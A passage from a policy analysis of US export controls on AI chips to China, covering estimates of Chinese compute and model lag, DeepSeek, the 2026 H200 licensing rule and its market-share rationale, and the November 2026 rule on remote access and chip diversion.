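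Harithas complains more broadly that analysts agree on the direction of the controls but not on what would count as success. As a result, he argues, they measure whatever is easy to count, and their verdicts swing between triumph and failure with each new chip or model. He proposes measuring the compute held by the best-equipped Chinese laboratory instead of by the whole country. This is a better indicator for frontier training because a model is trained on one developer's cluster, but it is harder to observe. Harithas expects China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps inside industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, so Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late.

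A lead that must last two years calls for different controls from one that must last twenty. According to Harithas, China can in the near term assemble enough smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips to match the largest American training clusters. He expects this to fail later, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips. If he is right, the controls will have little visible effect on models in the first few years, and the lack of one will not prove that they have failed. The forecast therefore needs a date by which the effect should appear, since otherwise supporters could keep saying that it is still to come.

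### Estimates of American and Chinese compute

CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.31 million AI accelerators, the general name for GPUs and other chips designed for AI. About 13.26 million of these would belong to AI laboratories and the largest cloud companies. The projection for China was about 4.6 million, a ratio of roughly three to one. Harithas built the Chinese figure from shipment data and forecasts by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm:

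- 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before BIS restricted them in 2023;
- 1.9 million H20s and B20s, weaker Nvidia chips for the Chinese market;
- 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips.

He gave no error range, and the paper uses both 4.6 million and 4.8 million for the Chinese total, while the parts add up to 4.59 million. The larger uncertainties come from what he left out, including smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The domestic figure is also doubtful. Miller cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement to Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but a large part of Huawei's supply in this period came from TSMC.

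Counting chips also overstates China's computing power, because the chips differ so much in performance. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' TPP ratios, one H200 matches six to seven H20s in peak arithmetic. If all 1.9 million chips were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H200s. They would do better than this on tasks limited by memory, which TPP doesn't measure.

Comparisons of computing speed can also mislead. Harithas compared the 2.21 million H100s that he expected leading American laboratories to hold at the end of 2024 with a Chinese government target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network. He rated each H100 at 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations a second), which gave the laboratories about 8,840 exaflops, nearly 30 times the target. An H100 reaches that speed only on low-precision numbers and under favourable assumptions. On 16-bit numbers it reaches about 1 petaflop. Unless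 the Chinese target uses the same convention, the true ratio could be several times smaller.

### Estimates of the gap between models

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to observe, because anyone can test a released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks into a single index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each level American models had reached. In January 2026 it estimated that the delay had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That range is wide enough that a change of two or three months could be noise. A model's release can also come well after its training ends.

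The result also depends on the test. In July 2025 Miller concluded from standard benchmarks that Chinese models were not significantly behind in capability. That September the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of 19 benchmarks, with the largest margins on software engineering and cyber tasks. Long practical tasks of this kind are probably closer to what security officials worry about than exam questions are. CAISI reported the difference in scores and did not convert it into months.

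None of these figures is compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. A seven-month delay could result from the controls, or it could be the normal lag for a follower who reads the leader's papers.

### How compute and model gaps can move apart

A simple model shows how the two gaps relate. Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which is the raw compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower has a fraction r of it, the follower's delay in years is:

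delay = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

In a hypothetical example, the leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the follower has one third as much, so the delay is about 9.5 months. If the follower then finds a method twice as efficient and the leader does not adopt it, r rises to two thirds and the delay drops to 3.5 months, though neither country's stock of chips has changed. If r instead stays at one third but the leader's growth slows to twofold a year, the delay becomes 19 months. An official tracking the model gap would report a great success, although the only change was slower American progress.

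Chip scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to pursue efficiency. Harithas expects them to look for algorithms that need less compute, and success would make chip controls less relevant. Developers also publish many of their methods, so an efficiency gain often spreads to both countries and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Distillation can bring a smaller model close to a stronger one on many tasks without comparable compute. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The framework's control on weights would have guarded against copying the stronger model but not against distillation, because the developer uses an ordinary online service and never receives the weights. BIS's conditions for approved data centres expressly left such access lawful.

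National chip totals leave out the compute that companies rent abroad. When a Chinese company trains its models on chips in a foreign data centre, those chips count towards another country's total. CNAS warned about training through the cloud in April 2025, and BIS did not restrict it directly until November 2026. Idle chips have the opposite effect, making a country's compute look larger than it is in practice. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies built data centres and ran them badly. If that is even roughly right, China's total of 4.6 million chips overstates the compute its developers use.

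### DeepSeek as evidence

People who say the controls failed usually point to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and that scored close to leading American models on well-known benchmarks. They argue that if the controls were supposed to keep Chinese developers well behind, a company founded in 2023, after the first controls took effect, should not have come so close.

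DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the opposite in a 2024 interview. Money had never been the company's difficulty, he said, and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1's release, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service. Miller presumes this was because it lacked the chips to meet demand. An executive at Tencent's cloud business likewise suggested that shortages of advanced chips could slow AI adoption in China.

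DeepSeek's strong model shows that the controls did not stop the company from approaching the frontier, but its chip shortage suggests that it would have done more with more chips. Liang's remarks are weak evidence of how much more, since almost every AI developer wants more chips and he had an interest in seeing the ban lifted. The restrictions on DeepSeek's service are better evidence because they drove customers away, though a sudden surge in demand can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips.

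DeepSeek is also a poor test of strict controls. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, says V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. R1 therefore shows what a capable team could do with chips that the first rule allowed. A developer that began with only H20s, or with Huawei's chips, would be a much better test of the later rules.

### Miller's three factors

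In his July 2025 assessment, Miller judged the controls separately on three outcomes: China's ability to make chips, the quality of its models, and its share of the global market for AI infrastructure, meaning the chips and servers in data centres.

Miller found that the controls had their largest effect on chipmaking. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if Washington had not persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The blocked order is documented, but the rest is his judgment about how Beijing and SMIC would have behaved. The effect he describes comes from controls on chipmaking tools, so an evaluator should not credit it to the restrictions on AI chips.

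When asked whether the chip controls had held China back on models, he answered "not really", although he allowed that American companies might pull ahead once they had built much larger clusters. Model progress is the outcome that matters for the slowdown goal. He thought the controls were more likely to affect deployment, since a company that can train a good model may still lack the chips to run it for millions of users.

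The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned that dividing the world into tiers was very unlikely to work and might backfire. Capped countries could, for example, turn to Chinese suppliers. The immediate danger of this was small, because Chinese companies had almost no share of AI infrastructure abroad and, in mid-2025, very little to sell there. Miller found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. But the caps were to run until 2027, and Miller considered how fast China could expand its chip production the most important uncertainty in his assessment.

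## The January 2026 H200 rule: selling chips to hold market share

Under the market-share goal, selling AI chips to a Chinese company counts as a gain because the customer stays with an American supplier and Huawei loses an order. The Trump administration applied this reasoning first to the H20 and then to the far more powerful H200. The rule that made H200 sales to China possible took effect on 15 January 2026. By mid-November, after one quarter of large sales, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China.

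### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needs a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need one anyway, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the government promised licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD, another American maker of AI chips, agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

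Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC, saying the United States would withhold its best chips but sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a weaker Nvidia chip should compete in China because otherwise Huawei would have the whole market. Jensen Huang had lobbied for years with similar arguments. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

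Few Chinese companies bought the H20 after the reversal. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than a thousandth of its revenue. About two weeks after Washington promised the licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had insulted senior Chinese leaders and hardened their response. Announcing dependence as a goal gives the customer's government a reason to resist it.

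### What the H200 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some license applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just meets them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of about 56,000, is far outside them.

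An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- It certifies that Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- It shows that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of US shipments of the same chip.
- It confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons users, including anyone who might rent access to them remotely, and describes how the buyer will screen its customers.
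- It sends every shipment to an independent laboratory in the United States, which may test a sample, to confirm that the chips perform as described.

The 50 percent cap is looser than it appears because the regulation counts total TPP since the chip first shipped to American customers, which lets the allowance build up over time. If American customers had bought two million H200s since launch (an invented figure), one million could go to China, even in a year when Americans bought none because they had moved to a newer model. The cap also compares only shipments of the same model. It leaves out the stronger chips that American companies own and the Huawei and smuggled chips in China, so it can't be used to judge whether China's total compute is approaching America's.

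The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The chips therefore travel to the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The tariff is a separate measure that BIS does not mention in the rule. President Trump promoted it as a benefit in its own right, writing in a post quoted by ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". Because the tariff is charged on imports, it also avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which lawyers had raised against the 15 percent deal. It makes American chips less profitable to sell or more expensive to buy, depending on who bears it, and either effect helps Huawei.

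### The purpose in the text

Lutnick, Sacks and Huang all based their arguments on market share, but the term does not appear in the rule. BIS wrote that it was acting to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leadership in AI. It said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, and that exports do not use up factory capacity in a way that harms national security. Officials also classified improved national security as the rule's main direct benefit, which exempted the rule from a presidential order on deregulation.

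A market-share target would set a minimum, such as the share of Chinese accelerator sales that American companies should still hold in 2027, but every limit in the rule is a maximum. Exporters must put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, and must stop selling at the cap even if the next buyer would turn to Huawei. A rule designed to hold market share would omit most of these conditions, which make sense as a way to limit what China gains.

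BIS could in principle measure its stated aim of keeping China's computing capabilities below America's, but it gave no estimate for either country and no date for a comparison. The standard is also weak, because China could reach 95 percent of American capability without breaching it, and few supporters of the slowdown goal would call that a success. The only effect BIS forecast in numbers was an increase in its own workload of about 100 licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

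### From an H200 sale to a weaker Huawei

The public argument still implies how the policy is supposed to work. If American companies keep selling to China, Chinese developers will keep using American software, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers and improve more slowly, and the revenue will pay for research that keeps American chips ahead.

Nvidia's software discourages developers from switching to Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, the company's own software platform, and a team that moves to Ascend has to adapt its code and tune it again for Huawei's equivalent. Developers who stay with CUDA also don't report faults in Huawei's tools or help improve them. Huawei is trying to make switching easier, and according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) it wants Ascend chips to run every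 AI model.

The argument assumes that Beijing will allow the purchases, that companies will buy H200s in place of Huawei chips, and that Nvidia needs the Chinese revenue to pay for its research. BIS never set out these assumptions. If companies buy H200s on top of the Huawei chips they would have bought anyway, Huawei's revenue stays the same.

### Licences granted and chips delivered

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these normally confidential records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for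 the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Mast, the committee's chairman, opposes the sales and chose what to publish, but the figures come from the licence records.

An approval allows a sale but does not require one, and for months few chips shipped. The US records label the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In mid-July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), which also reported that each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

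Beijing was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under BIS rules these chips had already reached China.

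| Stage | Number of chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Approved by BIS | more than 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Imports Beijing might approve in total | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 | AsiaOne |
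| Received by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | by early November 2026 | AsiaOne |

Nvidia's sales to China in one recent quarter were too low to account for the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or 7 to 11 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. Either the reported stockpile is too large, or Nvidia booked most of those sales in another quarter or has not yet recorded them.

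On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and Washington had just issued new restrictions. An evaluator who saw only that sales had stopped could not tell whether Beijing, Washington or Nvidia was responsible.

### What Beijing told buyers

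Chinese officials let companies buy some H200s but tried to control how they were used. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited quantities for training models. For inference, or running finished models, Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors.

This division undermines the case for selling. Chinese chips are weakest in training, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia still dominated training after Chinese makers had passed half of the home market. Inference uses large numbers of chips, which gives Huawei steady orders and users who will find faults in its software. If Beijing can enforce the split, it gets American chips where it needs them most without taking the larger inference market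 away from Huawei. Developers would stay on CUDA for training, as American officials hoped, but that would do much less to slow domestic substitution than it would without the split.

Chinese companies do want Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits. The cards' total list price was more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales that quarter. The orders could still fall through, and Beijing could block these cards too. If the cards are delivered, a product that the H200 rule does not affect will have helped Nvidia's position in China far more than the rule has.

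### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October he put it at zero. He was lobbying to reopen the market at the time, and a low figure helped his case. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm IDC, Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-centre accelerators in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent. Li reported that Chinese makers together had passed half, for which the smaller ones, such as Cambricon and Hygon, would need at least another 22 percent.

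Almost none of Nvidia's 34 percent share can have come from H200s sold under the new rule, because hardly any had arrived by the end of June. IDC's figure is therefore better treated as a baseline for the rule than as a result of it. An evaluator would compare it with the share in the second half of the year, but Nvidia sold the H200 in volume for only about three months before stopping. That is very little time to change what software Chinese developers use or how much chipmakers invest.

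Forecasters expect Nvidia's share to keep falling. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese products to take 90% of sales. At the end of September, Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said that Ascend already outsold Nvidia in China. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure and relied on data it had received. IDC's count stops in June, so both Xu and IDC could be right, but Xu has an obvious interest in the claim.

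Market share alone is also a crude measure of dependence. A company might spend more on Huawei chips than on Nvidia's and still train all its best models on CUDA. Nvidia might also keep a large share while developers no longer depend on it, if they learned to move their code easily between the two platforms. To test the software argument, an evaluator would have to find out how many Chinese teams write for each platform and how long they take to switch.

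### How many chips Huawei and SMIC can make

Estimates of Chinese output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the year before. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, intended to double its capacity for the 7-nanometre process used for these chips. Both reports describe plans, and both predate the H200 rule, so the rule cannot have caused the expansion. If the rule was meant to slow the expansion, an evaluator would need to know how much capacity SMIC would have built if the H200 had not been on sale.

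American controls both encourage and limit Chinese chip production. The ban on Nvidia's best chips raises demand for Chinese ones by giving Huawei customers it might never have won. The bans on advanced chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory restrict supply by limiting how many chips SMIC can make and how good they are. People who disagree about whether controls speed up or hold back Chinese chipmaking are usually talking about different effects.

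The effect of an H200 sale depends on whether Huawei's sales are limited by demand or by how many chips SMIC can make. If Huawei has unsold chips, it loses an order when a customer switches to Nvidia, and the market-share argument works. If Huawei already sells every chip SMIC can make for it, the H200 adds to China's compute and Huawei's revenue stays the same. A tripling of H200 prices suggests that advanced chips were scarce in 2026, which points towards production as the limit. This isn't conclusive, because buyers may have been paying extra for training performance that Huawei could not offer while weaker Huawei chips went unsold. The best evidence would be Huawei's delivery times and unsold stock, but no public source gives either.

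The market-share argument is stronger over a longer period. Investors base decisions about new factories on expected sales, and a reliable supply of H200s would make a Chinese competitor look riskier. But some of the investment comes from the Chinese state, which has reasons other than profit to build factories.

### Does Chinese revenue pay for American research?

The $2.4 billion in licensed Chinese sales was about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same quarter, which was $107.6 billion. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. With that much spare cash, Nvidia does not need Chinese sales to pay its engineers.

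Even a much larger Chinese business would not change this. Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it, the extra $12.5 billion a quarter would be less than half of what it paid out to shareholders. A better argument is that companies invest more in research when they expect more customers, however much cash they have. The effect could also be larger at AMD, which sells far fewer AI chips. Neither point applies strongly to the H200, a 2024 product whose design Nvidia has already paid for.

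### Would Beijing have replaced American chips anyway?

Critics of the rule say that selling chips cannot stop China from replacing them with its own, because Beijing decided to do so long ago. China set up a national fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 export controls. Beijing has also pushed out American products that Washington was willing to sell. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that officials had issued rules to phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers. On this view, H200 sales give China compute during the years when its own chips are weakest, and Beijing will replace Nvidia as soon as it can.

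Critics in Congress add that the compute itself is dangerous. In January Mast told a hearing that if Nvidia could sell freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was close to overtaking the United States, but warned that more American chips would help both its AI industry and its military. A week later, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill, opposed by the White House, to require licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). In April Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said after a classified briefing that export controls had strengthened the American advantage. Outsiders cannot check the evidence or whether it separated the effect of AI chip controls from that of controls on chipmaking equipment.

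Nvidia's best reply is its own sales record. If Huang's figure is right, the company held 95 percent of the Chinese market about seven years after Beijing set up its chip fund. Private companies bought the better product despite government plans, and turned to Huawei in large numbers only after Washington had cut off the better chips. This is good evidence that the controls sped up substitution, though Huawei's chips were also improving and would probably have won some customers anyway.

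Lifting the controls would not necessarily slow the switch to Chinese chips. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and then offered the much stronger H200. A Chinese company planning a data centre for the next five years has to expect the terms to change again, and its government has used that risk to justify buying domestic chips. Beijing restricted the H200 even while its internet companies were short of chips. The test for market share is therefore what Chinese buyers do when both governments let them choose, and they did not have that choice in 2026.

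## The November 2026 remote access rule: closing routes around the controls

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still rent one in another country. Its engineers log in remotely, upload their data and code, and download the trained model. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, so no controlled item enters China. On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule closed much of this route. The rule matters most for the slowdown goal, because the rented chips include the B300, which is far stronger than anything Washington has let Nvidia sell in China.

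### How renting and diversion work

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The January 2026 H200 rule, as published in the Federal Register, kept a presumption of denial for such buyers. But a data centre operator with no Chinese parent could buy the chips in a permitted country and sell access to them as a cloud service, as TechSpot describes.

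BIS could have included conditions on remote access in its export licences but historically did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested in May that the gap might be deliberate. On this view, renting let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept them as customers of American suppliers, and left Washington the option of withdrawing access later.

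*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the long sales chain through which chips are diverted. Nvidia sells some chips directly to data centres and others through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, a few large distributors, and many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. A reseller can declare that servers are for a data centre in Southeast Asia and then send them to China.

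Inspectors may not notice that servers are missing. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working copies of the missing servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was involved in chip diversion. It also rents Chinese companies access to chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore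 police checked Megaspeed's premises. Singapore's government has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. That arrangement would be rental, since the chips stayed in Malaysia. It is disputed whether such arrangements were always lawful. In the new rule, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable.

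### What the rule requires

The worldwide licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, which is what BIS means by "significant" compute. It binds any seller or reseller who knows that listed chips will go into such a data centre. Three further provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share resources and balance work over a network count as one.
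- An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it turns them over to Chinese ones above the threshold.
- A listed American chip stays under control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

BIS regulates the movement and use of goods, so the licence applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Selling chips to an American data centre is not an export, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that BIS has few tools to restrict remote access there. A Chinese company renting chips in a Virginia data centre therefore appears to fall outside the rule.

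The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. Lutnick determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS also made it harder for chip manufacturers such as TSMC to produce advanced chips for certain foreign designers without a licence.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
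| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions" |

An operator that misses the February deadline risks losing access to new chips. This threat is serious for a cloud company whose customers expect the latest models, but weaker for a company that already has all the chips it needs.

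### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H100 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H200, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data centre therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s. A B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so about 214 of them, or 27 servers of eight, are enough.

Frontier training clusters are hundreds of times larger than the threshold. Nvidia's spokesman gave 100,000 chips as the usual minimum for advanced AI systems, and the threshold is less than 1 percent of that. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is meant to house the equivalent of more than 300,000 B300s, about 1,400 times the threshold. A cluster at the threshold performs about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It would need more than four years at peak speed, or more than ten years at 40 percent of peak, to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled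 a model's weights.

The rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. If "advanced" means frontier models, BIS could have set the threshold more than ten times higher and still stopped every frontier training run in a rented data centre.

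There are reasons to set a lower threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which match the H100 in peak arithmetic speed, so its cluster was only 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 760 of these chips could complete in about five months. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out in December 2024 and is far behind it now, but it shows that a strong model doesn't necessarily need an enormous cluster. Developers also use smaller clusters for experiments, distillation, and the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful one.

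The threshold fits the aim less well in other ways. TPP measures speed, so 800 H100s rented for a weekend exceed the limit while 700 rented for two years do not, although the second customer does far more computing. The limit also appears to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers taken together. A provider renting 100 H100s to each of eight Chinese start-ups would then need a licence, even if none of the start-ups could train anything close to the frontier. The control also covers uses other than training, so a company that rents 1,000 chips to answer users' questions counts in the same way.

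The definition of linked data centres does more to target training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so an operator that splits a Chinese customer's cluster across several sites has to connect the sites, which then count as one data centre. Chips that run a finished model do not need to work together across sites, so a Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected data centres and use all 70,000 to serve users.

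The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) judges in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That suits the goal of denying Chinese companies large amounts of American compute for any purpose, which is broader than the aim BIS stated. But the threshold is too high for the military-denial goal, because the 16 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented come to about 2 percent of it.

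### The dispute inside the administration

BIS issued the rule, but its announcement describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, this was because the Commerce Department had resisted new restrictions for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them. Earlier in November, Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a White House meeting over his department's reluctance to designate Megaspeed as a potential security threat.

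President Trump said that Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow-up" with China. Avoiding conflict with Beijing is a separate consideration from military denial, a lead in AI or market share, and no measure of chips or models would show whether the delay was worthwhile. Politics also affected the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The rule appeared within days of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, which followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. BIS issued it without first asking for public comment.

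BIS described the rule's purpose differently in its announcement and in the rule itself. In the announcement, BIS said the purpose was to stop anyone from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. That purpose is met once Chinese companies stop renting restricted chips, whatever happens to their models. In the rule itself, the aim is to undermine the training of advanced models, and judging whether that has happened would require evidence about the models. BIS gave no baseline or target for either purpose in its announcement.

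Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the "first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes in the controls. Its effect depends heavily on enforcement by the Commerce Department, where officials had opposed the restrictions.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent or smuggle

Estimates of rented compute vary widely because cloud providers do not publish how much they supply to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts different chips by their performance relative to an H100. The analysis uses Epoch AI's figures, in which the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. The upper bound depends on how much compute is left after subtracting what American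 AI laboratories rent, so it is a limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, not an estimate of what they do rent.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead adds up the likely sources of Chinese compute, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and cloud access. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The upper bound for rental alone is nearly twice the top of ChinaTalk's range for all sources. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that rental could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). A third of ChinaTalk's total would be about 930,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the range for rental, though the total should be larger by 2027.

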